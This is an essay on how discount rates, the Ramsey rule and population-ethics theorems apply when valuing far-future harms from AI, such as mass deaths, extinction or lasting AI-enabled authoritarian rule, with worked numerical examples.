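# Discounting far-future harms from AI under certainty and under uncertainty

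## What a discount rate contains and what it does to distant harms

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments do it whenever they compare a payment now with a return years away, for a road, a vaccine stockpile or a nuclear waste store. The yearly rate at which the weight falls is the social discount rate, r. The choice of r has a moderate effect on the result of an appraisal over ten or twenty years, but over centuries it can determine the result by itself. Some of the harms people fear from artificial intelligence are that far away, or would begin soon and last that long, so the case for paying now to prevent them depends heavily on r.

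Discounting is usually used in cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists everything a project uses up and everything it yields, puts a money value on each item, and recommends the project if the benefits exceed the costs. According to *Discounting the Future* (Broome 1994), these values are market prices where a market exists, and otherwise the amount people would be willing to pay, as with street lighting or safety equipment in a nuclear power station. If the items fall in different years, the analyst converts each to a present value before comparing them. At an annual discount rate r, a benefit worth B in year t has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t.

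Suppose that an AI system will cause 10 million deaths in 200 years, and that a measure taken today would prevent them. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the weight of a death halves roughly every twenty years. Over 200 years it is divided by 1.035 to the power of 200, or about 973, so the 10 million deaths count as much as about 10,300 deaths today. A government that used this rate and would pay £2 million to prevent a death this year would pay little more than £2,000 now to prevent one of these. It would also reject a measure that prevented all 10 million deaths but caused 11,000 today.

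The UK government's headline discount rate was 3.5% for many years, and the government has now lowered it to 3% (University of York, 2026). Applying a flat 3.5% to deaths is an illustration and was never official practice over such a span. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives a lower rate for effects on life and health, and both rates fall after year 30.

### Money and welfare

Much of the disagreement over discounting arises because economists and philosophers use the word for different operations. Broome observes that economists mostly discount commodities, the things people buy and sell, while philosophers who object to discounting usually have well-being in mind. He illustrates commodity discounting with wine. At $5 a bottle, $100 buys twenty bottles today. In a bank at 10% interest, it becomes $110 next year, which buys about twenty-one bottles at next year's price of $5.25. Next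 year's bottle therefore costs about $4.75 in today's money, 5% less than a bottle now, even if it will give exactly as much pleasure. A person can therefore consistently discount the wine without discounting the pleasure of drinking it.

Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes the two rates as hurdles. For a policy that lowers welfare by one unit this year and raises it next year, the pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the percentage by which the gain must exceed the loss before the policy counts as an improvement. If ρ is zero, any gain larger than one unit is enough. The social discount rate, r, is the corresponding hurdle for giving up a pound of consumption this year in return for more next year.

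The Ramsey rule connects the two:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how quickly the welfare from an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much welfare from an extra pound. If η = 2, they get a quarter as much.

The rule follows from a break-even condition. Giving up a pound now loses the welfare that a pound brings at today's consumption. If that pound is invested at a return of r, someone gets 1 + r pounds next year, but each pound brings only 1/(1 + g)^η as much welfare because people have grown richer. The appraiser also multiplies next year's welfare by a discount factor β = 1/(1 + ρ). Gain and loss balance when 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η, which is approximately r = ρ + ηg for small yearly rates.

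The rule in this form has no term for probability. Appraisers often add one, because some disaster may prevent a future benefit from ever arriving. HM Treasury's 3.5% rate is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for "catastrophic risk" and 2.0% for growth (η of 1.0 times g of 2.0%). HM Treasury classes the first two together as time preference, though the reasons for including them are quite different. The catastrophic risk allowance is close to a hazard rate h, the yearly probability of a specified event given that it has not yet happened, but it also includes a small premium because costs and benefits tend to rise and fall with incomes.

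Each part, acting alone for 200 years, does the following to the 10 million deaths:

| Part of the rate | Yearly rate | Equivalent deaths today |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 3.7 million |
| Catastrophic risk (roughly h) | 1.0% | 1.4 million |
| Growth (ηg) | 2.0% | 190,000 |
| All of them together | 3.5% | 10,300 |

Growth makes up most of the discount rate, but it is the hardest part to justify applying to deaths. If consumption rises by 2% a year, people in 200 years will be about 52 times as rich as people now. An extra pound will mean little to them, but it does not follow that their lives will. HM Treasury leaves the growth term out for effects on health and life because the welfare from an additional year of life does not decline as incomes rise. That change alone lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the discounted figure from 10,300 deaths to about 510,000.

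Broome reaches a similar view by considering welfare. Saving a life in a hundred years presumably adds as much well-being as saving one now, so anyone who declines to discount well-being should decline to discount lifesaving too. But he sees a puzzle here. Suppose a health service could withhold money from lifesaving this year, invest it and save more people next year. If those later lives count just as much, it is always better to wait, and nobody is ever saved. One possible answer, he suggests, is that societies first save the people with the most to gain, so as more people are saved, later rescues add less welfare on average. Because no market brings the cost of lifesaving into line with its value, an appraiser has to estimate the welfare directly instead of relying on an interest rate.

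### Certain and uncertain outcomes

An outcome is a complete description of how things go, including who lives, when, and how well. Outcomes are certain when the appraiser knows which one each action will produce. When the appraiser can only list an action's possible outcomes with a probability for each, the outcome is uncertain, and the list is called a prospect. All real decisions about AI involve uncertain outcomes. For example, a measure might cut the probability of the catastrophe in 200 years from 2% to 1%. It would then prevent an expected 100,000 deaths, which count as about 100 deaths today when discounted at 3.5% a year.

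That example involves both the probability that the AI catastrophe happens and the probability that an unrelated disaster comes first and leaves nobody for the AI system to harm. The 1.0% in the discount rate is supposed to cover the second probability, but an appraiser can instead leave it out of the rate and multiply the expected benefit by the chance that society survives. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, point out that for any adjustment to the rate, there is an adjustment to the expected benefits with the same effect on present value. Expressing a probability as a discount rate is therefore convenient but optional, and it makes the probability harder to see.

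Ranking outcomes requires a view of what counts. Welfarism is the view that only people's welfare counts. On most versions, the unit is a person's lifetime utility, a number for how well their whole life goes for them. The standard discounting formula, as Greaves (2017) sets it out in *Discounting for Public Policy*, instead adds up well-being moment by moment and attaches a weight to each date. The difference matters because a life as a whole has a value to the person, but the formula weights its years separately.

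Strong Pareto requires a ranking to treat two outcomes as equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and to treat one as better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Hardly anyone objects to this at first sight, but the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that a rule cannot discount welfare by date if it respects strong Pareto and ranks outcomes known with certainty by lifetime utility.

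### Three kinds of harm from AI

Whether and how a discount rate applies depends on who is harmed and what they lose. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals or water supplies would kill or injure people who exist whether or not the attack takes place, so the appraiser can compare each victim's lifetime utility with and without the attack. The 10 million deaths can be treated the same way, but only as a simplification, because over 200 years a large policy also changes who is born. Broome includes this complication in his account from the start.

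Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent later generations from existing. How bad it is that those generations never exist depends on whether adding a person with a good life makes an outcome better, and choosing a discount rate does not answer that question. Greaves notes that the standard framework takes population as given. Anyone who uses its formula to compare populations of different sizes has adopted total utilitarianism, perhaps unintentionally. On that view, the outcome with the larger sum of welfare is better.

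A third possibility is a lasting bad condition of society, such as a government that uses AI surveillance to hold on to power for centuries. People go on living, but their lives are worse than they could have been. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a loss of one unit of welfare a year has a present value of 27.7 units if it lasts a century and 28.6 if it lasts forever, so permanence adds about 3%. At 0.1%, these values are 95 and 1,000. The growth term may also change sign. The usual rate is based on the assumption that later people will be richer. Greaves points out that if they turn out poorer, the effect of η reverses, so a higher η lowers the discount rate and gives their losses more weight.

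In all of these cases, the losses can occur long after the event that causes them. Suppose that extinction comes in ten years, and that humanity would otherwise have continued at a steady size and level of welfare for hundreds of thousands of years. If lives that never begin count as losses, almost all the life lost lies in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3.5%, an appraiser who treats the whole loss as occurring on the date of the event multiplies it by 0.71. One who discounts each year's loss from the year in which it occurs finds that about 97% of the discounted total falls in the first century after the event. The standard formula requires the second procedure. Believing that dangerous AI may arrive soon therefore does not remove the discounting problem, since much of what is at stake may still be centuries away.

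### From Ramsey to the Stern Review

Economists and philosophers have argued over welfare discounting for about as long as the formula has existed. Frank Ramsey, the philosopher and economist after whom the rule is named, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weakness of imagination, though Broome notes that he then included such a discount in some of his own calculations. A. C. Pigou described government as the trustee of unborn generations, with a duty to protect them from the present generation's preference for itself. Stephen Marglin replied in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of people who are now members of the body politic. The dispute became public with the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, published in 2006. Nicholas Stern set pure time preference at zero, added 0.1% a year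 for the chance of human extinction from causes other than climate change, and took η as 1 and growth as 1.3%, for a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who argued that the rate should match returns observable in the market, used about 5%. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much climate action was worth its cost almost entirely to this difference. At a flat 1.4%, the 10 million deaths count as about 620,000 deaths today, and at a flat 5% they count as about 580.

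The thousandfold gap between two serious economists is too wide for anyone appraising a measure against AI catastrophe to accept a discount rate without examining it. They need to ask whether a proof about outcomes that are certain should guide the appraisal of measures whose outcomes never are, and how much of the usual rate still applies to far-future harms once each part of it must be justified separately.

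## How strong Pareto excludes discounting when outcomes are certain

The proof concerns only one part of the discount rate, the pure rate of time preference ρ, and the discount factor β that it applies to later welfare. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) reached this proof in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* as a by-product of work on outcomes with different numbers of people, and concluded that social discounting is "ruled out in an intertemporal welfarist environment". Ten years later they published a simpler version with a fixed population. The economist Tyler Cowen had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. According to Samida and Weisbach, he derived a zero rate between generations from four axioms, including Pareto indifference, the half of strong Pareto that deals with ties.

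### The model and its axioms

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) set out the fixed-population version in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*. The same people, at least three of them, live in every outcome, and time is divided into periods of any chosen length. Each outcome specifies every person i's lifetime utility u_i, birth date s_i and length of life, all of which may differ between outcomes. Length of life has a finite maximum. The problem is to rank the outcomes from this information, which includes no probabilities.

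*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) gives a reason for using whole lives. A rule that maximises average well-being one period at a time would recommend painlessly killing anyone below the average, as long as nobody else was affected, because the average among the survivors would rise. If the rule uses lifetime well-being instead, a killing shortens a life but leaves the number of lives unchanged, so the victim's loss counts against the killing.

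They place four requirements on the ranking. The first is strong Pareto, which now applies regardless of when people are born or how long they live. Its first part, which deals with ties, rests on an idea they take from Robert Goodin, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. A long life is normally worth more to the person than a short one, but lifetime utility already includes that advantage, so counting length separately would count it twice.

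Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when two people swap their entire lives, including their birth dates. It rules out only special treatment for a named person. A discounter can accept anonymity alone, since a rule can give less weight to everyone born later, regardless of who they are. But anonymity and strong Pareto together imply that any two outcomes with the same set of lifetime utilities are equally good, no matter who has which utility or when they live.

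Continuity requires that small changes in lifetime utility never cause a jump in the ranking. It excludes rules that always give priority to the worst-off person affected, however small that person's gain and however large the loss to everyone else.

The last axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, is less familiar. Suppose some people's lives are over before anyone else in the comparison is born, and their lives are the same in both outcomes. The axiom requires that the ranking not depend on how good those lives were. The paper's example of such a person is Euclid. One rule the axiom excludes multiplies the lowest lifetime utility by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, and adds the results. Say two people yet to be born would have lifetime utilities of 10 and 30 under one policy, and 14 and 23 under another. If Euclid's lifetime utility was 0, the rule ranks the second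 policy higher, by 51 to 50. If it was 40, the rule ranks the first higher, by 130 to 128. The choice between the policies would then depend on how good Euclid's life was. The axiom is also practical, because information about the well-being of the long dead is very hard to get.

The past still matters in this model because the ranking assesses whole lives, and people alive today have already lived part of theirs. The axiom does not allow an appraiser to ignore that part, since it applies only to people whose lives are over. If every generation overlapped with every other, the axiom would have no effect.

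### A better life that ranks lower

Suppose β is 1/2 per period and two outcomes differ only in one person's life. Everyone else has the same lifetime utility, birth date and length of life in both.

| Outcome | Birth period | Lifetime utility | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 5.5 |

A rule that discounts lifetime utility by birth date ranks A above B. But strong Pareto ranks B above A, because the person is better off in B and nobody is worse off. The discounting rule therefore violates strong Pareto.

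A discount factor of 1/2 is extreme, but a milder one narrows the range of utilities that produce the conflict without eliminating it. At HM Treasury's 0.5% a year for pure time preference, a life of utility 100 that begins this year ranks above the same person's life of utility 100.4 that begins next year, because 100.4 divided by 1.005 is about 99.9. Discounting also misranks lives that are bad overall. With β = 1/2, a life of utility −10 in period 0 counts as −10, and a life of utility −11 in period 1 counts as −5.5, so the delayed life ranks higher even though the delay makes it worse.

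Blackorby and colleagues give a general form of the argument that covers every rule sensitive to birth dates, including rules that favour later people. Any such rule ranks one birth date above another for some lifetime utility. By continuity, it still ranks the favoured date higher if the person would have slightly lower utility there, provided the reduction is small enough. The rule therefore favours a change that makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

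The argument requires that the same person could have been born at either date. Some philosophers deny this, but the authors point out that variation in the length of pregnancy is enough for the argument.

The standard discounting formula, which weights well-being moment by moment, fails in the same way. If a whole life is moved one year later, with every year just as good as before, the formula multiplies each year's welfare, and therefore the life's total, by another factor of β. If the life was good, the outcome ranks lower even though the person has lost nothing. To avoid this, an appraiser would have to weight each year of a life by the person's age instead of the calendar date.

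### The full theorem

The comparison of A and B shows which rules fail. The fourth part of Blackorby and colleagues' main theorem identifies the rules that remain. An anonymous ranking satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and independence of the utilities of the dead if and only if it is a form of generalized utilitarianism. That means there is a continuous, increasing function φ such that an outcome with lifetime utilities u_1, …, u_n is at least as good as one with utilities v_1, …, v_n exactly when

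φ(u_1) + … + φ(u_n) ≥ φ(v_1) + … + φ(v_n)

The same φ applies to everyone, whenever they are born and however long they live.

It is easy to check that such a rule satisfies the axioms. Deriving the sum from the axioms is harder. By the first part of strong Pareto, changing birth dates or lengths of life doesn't affect the ranking if lifetime utilities stay the same. Ranking outcomes is therefore equivalent to ranking lists of lifetime utilities, and this step alone rules out discounting.

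The next step extends independence of the utilities of the dead to everyone unaffected by a choice, including people who are alive at the time or not yet born. Suppose that Ann has the same lifetime utility in two outcomes, while Bob and Carol do not. Now suppose that Ann is instead born in the earliest period, and Bob and Carol are born so late that even the longest possible life starting in that period would already have ended. This doesn't change the ranking of the two outcomes, because everyone's lifetime utilities stay the same. But Ann is now dead before Bob and Carol are born, so independence of the utilities of the dead makes her utility level irrelevant to the ranking. Moving everyone back to their original dates doesn't change the ranking either, so her utility level is irrelevant there too.

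An older theorem, based on work by Gerard Debreu and W. M. Gorman, completes the proof. With three or more people, a continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and ignores unaffected people in this way must order outcomes by the sum of a function of each person's utility. Anonymity makes this function the same for everyone.

Someone who thinks that benefits should not simply be added up, perhaps because it matters how equal people are compared with one another, can avoid that conclusion by rejecting independence of the utilities of the dead. They still cannot discount by birth date, because strong Pareto excludes that even without the other three axioms.

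The theorem rules out discounting the 10 million deaths 200 years from now for pure time preference. If each victim would lose as much lifetime utility as a victim today, and from the same starting level, generalized utilitarianism gives these deaths the same weight as 10 million deaths today.

### What a discounter has to give up

Welfarism itself follows from three assumptions. The ranking must cover every logically possible pattern of utilities, birth dates and lengths of life. It must rank two outcomes as equally good when everyone is equally well off in both. And how it ranks two outcomes must depend only on information about those two. A discounter who wants to avoid the theorem will normally reject the second assumption, and Blackorby and colleagues worked out what follows from rejecting it.

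They replace strong Pareto with a weaker requirement that applies only when each person has the same birth date in both outcomes. This requirement doesn't apply to A and B, because the person's birth date differs between them. They also assume that a suitable change in lifetime utility can always make up for a change in birth date. With the other axioms unchanged, outcomes must still be ranked by a sum, but the function applied to a person's utility may now depend on when the person is born. This allows many different weights, including ones that favour people born in one particular century.

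Economists' usual form of discounting requires one more axiom, stationarity. Suppose that everyone's birth is delayed by the same number of periods in both of two outcomes. Stationarity requires the ranking of the two to stay the same. The resulting rule ranks outcomes by the sum of

β^(s_i) × φ(u_i)

over all individuals, where β is some positive number. The exponential form comes from repeating the delay. Stationarity forces a delay of one period to multiply everyone's transformed utility by a common factor, so a delay of two periods multiplies it by the square of that factor, and so on. Weights that fall quickly at first and more slowly later break stationarity. An abstract of the authors' earlier article, *Birth-Date Dependent Population Ethics* (1997), reports a parallel result for populations of variable size.

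The published proof has a gap at β = 1, because one step divides by 1 − β. There, stationarity also permits a rule that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each period a birth is delayed. This rule is not geometric discounting, but it conflicts with the original strong Pareto axiom just as clearly.

These axioms do not require β to be less than 1. They also allow β = 1, which gives no discounting, and β above 1, which gives later people more weight than earlier ones. So stationarity and the weaker Pareto requirement permit pure time preference but give no reason for it. A discounter who accepts them still needs a premise that favours people who live earlier. One candidate is the wish to spare the present generation very large sacrifices.

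Accepting the weaker requirement makes little difference in many practical choices. If a measure prevents an attack on a hospital, the patients have the same birth dates whether or not the attack takes place, so the measure counts as an improvement under both versions of Pareto when nobody loses. The two versions differ only when someone's birth date changes. But the discounter has to explain why a gain to one person, with no loss to anyone, should stop being an improvement when that person is also born later. Answering "because it is later" only repeats the rule, and a view that counts only welfare offers no other reason. The discounter therefore has to hold that dates of birth matter in themselves, or that obligations to people nearby in time matter in addition to welfare.

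### Impatience, priority and money

The theorem takes each person's lifetime utility as given and does not say how to calculate it. Perhaps a pleasant year at 20 contributes more to a life than an equally pleasant year at 80, because people are impatient and their own preferences are the right guide, or perhaps all years contribute equally. Both measures are compatible with the axioms, provided that a year's weight depends on the person's age and not on the date. A death at 80 would remove less lifetime utility on the first measure than on the second, but the loss would be the same in 2026 as in 2226.

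The function φ can also express a view on inequality. Suppose φ is the square root, for lives with positive utility. Raising someone's lifetime utility from 4 to 9 then adds 1 to the total, while raising someone else's from 100 to 105 adds only about 0.25. If later generations have better lives than earlier ones, an equal gain to them therefore counts for less. This can look exactly like pure time preference. For example, if φ is the logarithm and lifetime utility rises by 0.5% from each year's births to the next, the weight on a small gain also falls by 0.5% a year. But the weight depends on how well people's lives go. If an AI-run dictatorship made people in 2226 worse off than people today, the same φ would give their losses more weight than ours, whereas a positive ρ would still give them less.

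Discounting money also remains possible, because the axioms rank lifetime utilities and don't apply directly to money. When ρ is zero, the Ramsey rule still has its growth term, which an appraiser can apply to consumption without treating anyone's welfare as less important.

### Cowen's argument from waiting

Cowen has also argued against pure time preference without an axiomatic model. *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?* (Cowen 2001) considers the common justification that people are impatient and prefer to have good things sooner. This may justify discounting a benefit to someone who has to wait for it, but people do not wait before they are born. If a benefit arrives in forty years for a person born in thirty, that person will wait at most ten years, so impatience cannot justify discounting over the full forty. Cowen calls this the "No Waiting" argument. He returned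 to it in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), adding that medieval peasants gained nothing just from being born before us.

One might conclude that welfare should be discounted within a life but not before it begins. Cowen shows that this compromise leads to trouble. Suppose that the year is 2000 and a government must choose between two policies, both of which pay off in 2020:

- Nuclear waste disposal would give 100 units of utility to someone who will be born in 2010.
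- Old-age insurance would give 110 units to someone who is already alive.

The compromise discounts the first benefit for ten years and the second for twenty. At 3% a year, the 100 units have a present value of 74.4 and the 110 units a present value of 60.9, so the government chooses waste disposal. Any rate above about 0.96% gives the same result. If the government reconsidered a week before the benefits arrive, both people would be alive with a week to wait, so it would prefer the 110 units. It would regret its choice, although it had learned nothing new.

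The reversal disappears if the same rate applies within lives and before them, and Cowen accepts that a uniform positive rate would be consistent over time. But it would discount for years in which nobody was waiting. He therefore sees three options: reject the No Waiting argument, accept inconsistent choices, or stop discounting utility. He prefers the third, though he describes the case for it as prima facie, not a knockdown argument. He thinks this option is less strange than it sounds, because people can still prefer to have goods sooner when the goods would do more for them now than later. They would have no additional reason to discount the resulting utility.

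The argument succeeds against those who base social discounting on individual impatience, but it is much weaker against Marglin's appeal to the preferences of present citizens, who may care less about later people for reasons unrelated to impatience.

Another solution, which Cowen does not list, is to count a person's years of waiting from birth. His example counts them from the date of the decision for the person who is already alive. If the insured person will be 60 in 2020, an appraiser who counts from birth discounts the 110 units for sixty years, to about 19, while the 100 units for the ten-year-old are still worth 74. These figures are the same in 2000 and a week before the payment, so the government never changes its mind. It also never discounts for the years before a birth. However, it consistently favours a smaller benefit to a child over a larger one to a 60-year-old, which raises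 the question of how to treat people of different ages who are alive at the same time.

### Overlapping generations

In *Equity between overlapping generations* (2008), the economist John Quiggin argues that generations overlap, contrary to the usual picture of a current generation making decisions that affect a separate future one. A rule that discounts the lifetime utility of people born later must therefore also discount that of young people alive today. With a pure time preference of 3% a year and twenty-five years between generations, the lifetime welfare of a 50-year-old counts about twice as much as their child's and about four times as much as their grandchild's, even though all three are alive. This is incompatible with giving equal weight to all living people.

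Quiggin presented the argument in a 2012 blog post, *“Future generations” are already here*, and a reader objected that a 50-year-old has fewer years left than a 25-year-old, so the value of their remaining life should be smaller even after discounting. But Quiggin's ratio compares entire lives, each valued from its start. The older person's life counts for more because it began earlier, regardless of how many years each person has left.

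Quiggin's formal result uses a model in which each generation lives for two periods, youth and old age, and the young of one generation are alive at the same time as the old of the previous one. A person's lifetime utility is the sum of their utility in the two periods. He assumes that social welfare rises if some people's lifetime utility rises and nobody's falls, and that rankings are transitive and do not depend on unaffected generations. Crucially, he also assumes utilitarianism within periods, meaning that the utilities of people alive at the same time count equally.

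The proof passes a unit of utility from one generation to the next. Moving a unit from the first generation's youth to its old age leaves that generation's lifetime utility unchanged, so the outcome is equally good. In that second period, the first generation is old and the second is young. Transferring the unit from the old to the young leaves the period's total utility unchanged, so the outcome is again equally good. Repeating these two steps moves the unit to the second generation's old age, then to the third generation's youth, and so on. A unit of utility therefore has the same social value however far along the chain it goes, and the right objective is the undiscounted sum.

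This argument keeps everyone's actual birth date, so someone who thinks that birth dates are fixed can still find it convincing. That makes it a useful companion to the theorem of Blackorby and colleagues. Its own weak point is the assumption about people who are alive together.

Quiggin had first published an informal version in a 2007 blog post, *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations*, in which he wrote that the answer was, "somewhat surprisingly to me", zero. He was surprised that this holds even if individuals are impatient. He measures the utility of old age after reducing it for impatience. If a person gets less lifetime utility from a meal at 80 than from the same meal at 20, moving consumption from the old to the young increases total utility in every period. Impatience therefore leads to each generation consuming more in youth and less in old age, with no generation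 counting for more than another.

Maya Eden, an economist who examined this consequence in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden 2023), considers it far more troubling than Quiggin does. She asks society to make two comparisons. Let R be the amount of extra consumption in old age that a person would accept in place of one unit in youth, and let M be the amount for a young person that society values as highly as one unit for an old person alive at the same time. When consumption is constant, the social discount rate between the old people of one generation and the old people of the next satisfies

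1 + r = R × M

Suppose that R is 2, so people would accept two units in old age in place of one in youth. If society values consumption equally at all ages, M is 1 and r is 100% per generation, so the consumption of the next generation's old people counts half as much as that of the current generation's old people. If society gives the two generations equal weight, r is zero and M must be 1/2, so a unit for an old person is worth half a unit for a young one. To have both M equal to 1 and r equal to zero, society must set R at 1, which overrules people's own preferences about when to consume.

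The effect is large with realistic figures. If individuals discount their own future utility at 4% a year and η is 1, a planner who gives all generations equal weight would have an 80-year-old consume about a tenth as much as a 20-year-old. A planner with a ρ of 4% would give them equal amounts. Eden says that Quiggin's result relies heavily on individuals having no time preference. This is correct if treating living people equally means valuing their consumption equally at every age. But the objection does not refute Quiggin's proof, because he counts utility after people's own impatience has reduced it and openly accepts the shift towards the young.

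Eden's result shows that zero discounting between generations has a drawback its supporters can easily overlook. An appraiser must favour the young when distributing consumption, override people's impatience or give later generations less weight. The third choice is by far the worst for distant catastrophes. Setting ρ at 4% to keep consumption equal across ages would reduce the 10 million deaths in 200 years to the equivalent of about 3,900 today. Overriding impatience is more familiar, and Eden notes that governments already do something like it when they subsidise saving for retirement.

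## What the theorem assumes about birth dates, impartiality and population

The comparison that ruled out discounting assumes that the same person could be born in either period 0 or period 1. The proof also assumes anonymity, meaning that it does not matter who has which life, and it compares only outcomes that contain the same people. All three assumptions can be challenged, and the last is the hardest to keep when deciding what to do about an AI catastrophe centuries away.

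### One person, two birth dates

Blackorby and colleagues' model allows anyone to be born in any period, so it includes outcomes in which Euclid is born in 2226. An obvious objection is that such outcomes are impossible because a person's birth date is fixed. Blackorby and colleagues accept that nobody could be born at a completely arbitrary time, and rely only on the fact that pregnancies vary in length by a few weeks.

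A difference of a few weeks in birth dates can settle a question about centuries because small exchanges can be linked in a chain. Suppose that each period is one month, and that Ann would normally be born in January and Bob in March, but either could be born in February. Ann has a lifetime utility of 10 and Bob has 4.

1. Move both births to February and leave the utilities as they are. By strong Pareto, the new outcome is exactly as good as the old one.
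2. Ann and Bob now have the same birth month. Swap their lives, so that Ann has 4 and Bob has 10. By anonymity, the outcome is still exactly as good.
3. Move Ann's birth back to January and Bob's back to March. By strong Pareto, this makes no difference either.

A life of 10 beginning in January and a life of 4 beginning in March are therefore exactly as good as the reverse. A rule that discounts by birth date ranks the first arrangement higher, so it violates one of the two axioms. Bob can then make the same exchange with Carol, who would normally be born in May, and about 1,200 such exchanges cover 200 years. At a pure time preference of 0.5% a year, the weights on two births two months apart differ by less than 0.1%. Over 200 years these differences compound to a factor of 2.7, but the axioms require each difference to be zero.

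Medical technology strengthens the reply, because a clinic can freeze an embryo and transfer it years later. A discounter might attach the weights to dates of conception instead. But if a person's identity depends on coming from a particular egg and sperm, the same person could have been conceived some hours earlier or later, so the chain still works, though it needs many more links.

A stricter objection is that the date of birth is part of who someone is, so a child born even one period later would be a different child. Few people would say this of a baby born a week late. For those who would, Blackorby and colleagues offer another reply, which merges strong Pareto and anonymity into a single axiom modeled on a grading principle that the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed in 1966. To compare two outcomes with the same number of people, one lists the lifetime utilities in each from lowest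 to highest. If the lists are identical, the outcomes are equally good. If one list is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one, its outcome is better. No individual has to appear in both outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether the same person could have been born later.

This reply works, but it changes the argument. A discounter could accept strong Pareto and anonymity separately before seeing what they imply together, but could not accept the merged axiom even at first sight, because it directly implies that a good life now and a poor one in 2226 are exactly as good as a poor life now and a good one in 2226. The authors think the axiom has strong ethical appeal, and many readers will agree, but it comes close to restating the conclusion.

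### What anonymity contributes

Strong Pareto often gets all the credit for ruling out discounting, but it can't do this alone. Let A and B now stand for two people, with B born 200 years after A, and suppose that an appraiser ranks outcomes by

u(A) + 0.01 × u(B)

This rule satisfies strong Pareto. Raising either person's utility without lowering the other's raises the sum, and if both utilities stay the same, so does the sum. The formula contains no dates, so moving B's birth by a month or a century doesn't affect the ranking. The rule also satisfies continuity and independence of the utilities of the dead. Yet it counts B's welfare at a hundredth of A's, as would a discount rate of about 2.3% a year over 200 years. An appraiser could assign a weight of this kind to everyone who will ever live, with lower weights for people expected to be born later. The recommendations would match an ordinary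 discounter's in almost every practical case.

Only anonymity excludes the rule. If A has a utility of 10 and B has 0, the weighted sum is 10. If they swap lives, the sum falls to 0.1, because B's utility gets a hundredth of the weight of A's. Under anonymity, the two outcomes must be equally good. Strong Pareto therefore rules out weights attached to dates, but anonymity is needed to rule out weights attached to people.

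Anonymity is a form of impartiality, but a discounter can accept it without already conceding impartiality between generations. Blackorby and colleagues describe anonymity as easy to defend because it lets other facts about people, including their birth dates, affect the ranking. The argument is therefore not circular, since its conclusion follows only when strong Pareto is added.

The argument needs little impartiality. At each link in the chain of exchanges, anonymity applies only to two people born in the same month. Quiggin's proof likewise assumes equal treatment only among people who are alive at the same time. Anyone who keeps the weight of 0.01 must therefore be partial at some link. If the weights fall evenly over 200 years, Bob counts for about 0.4% less than Ann even when both are born in February and have identical lives. The difference is small enough to tolerate, but it is hard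 to think of a reason for it, since the only thing that distinguishes them is that Bob was due in March.

Some philosophers reject impartiality over time for a reason that the chain does not address. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, quotes Simon Caney's argument that discriminating by a person's location in time is as arbitrary as discriminating by race, gender or class. Lloyd answers that many people already accept stronger duties to their families, friends and compatriots. These duties depend on the relation between the person acting and the person affected, and closeness in time could be a relation of the same kind. He distinguishes this claim about what people are required to do from claims about which outcome is better. A mother can believe that she must save her own child before a stranger's without believing that the world is better if her child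 lives instead. Someone who favours the near future on these grounds can accept anonymity, strong Pareto and the whole theorem as an account of which outcomes are better, and deny only that people should always bring about the better outcome.

### Different people

Strong Pareto applies to two outcomes only if exactly the same people live in both. This is approximately true for an attack on a hospital next year, but almost never for a large policy over a long period. Who is born depends on which egg and sperm meet, and therefore on who has children together and when. *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) lists things that affect the numbers and identities of future people, among them child allowances, the education of young women, environmental damage and war. A ten-year restriction on AI development would also affect who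 is born, because it would change where people work and live, and therefore whom they meet. Their children would be different people, who would have different children, and after enough generations the outcomes with and without the restriction might have nobody in common.

Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Suppose a government rejects the measure that would have prevented the 10 million deaths, and one of the victims is a woman who dies in 2226 at the age of 30. Her life was worth living, and if the government had adopted the measure, her parents would never have met and she would not have existed. It is therefore hard to say that the decision made her worse off. If the same is true of every other victim, the failure to prevent 10 million deaths was worse for none of them.

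Strong Pareto does not apply when a policy changes who is born later, even if the policy makes everyone now alive better off. Taken strictly, it ranks very few of the outcomes that matter in assessing far-future harm.

The theorem must instead rely on anonymity, in a stronger form than before. In the fixed-population model, anonymity allowed people to swap lives. In their 2001 paper, Blackorby and colleagues require any two outcomes that differ only in the identities of the people alive to be equally good, so that one person can also replace another. They present this as a solution to the non-identity problem. Suppose three people live in 2226 with lifetime utilities of 50, 40 and 10 if the government does nothing, and three different people live then with utilities of 50, 40 and 45 if it acts. By anonymity, the first outcome would be equally good if the second group lived those lives instead.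 Both outcomes then contain the same three people, so strong Pareto applies, and the outcome with 45 in place of 10 is better.

How convincing this is depends on what one thinks matters about the three people. If what matters is how well lives go, it would be odd for the outcome with 45 to be no better merely because someone else is living that life. But the replacement step is harder to accept if what matters is that nobody has a complaint, because the person with 10 no longer has a better life available.

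Duncan Purves uses the second way of thinking to defend discounting. As Lloyd summarises the argument, the further away people are in time, the more likely they are to owe their existence to a policy. If their lives are worth living, they have some reason to be glad that the government chose it. Purves concludes that appraisers may discount the later costs of policies that change who is born, as long as nobody ends up with a life not worth living.

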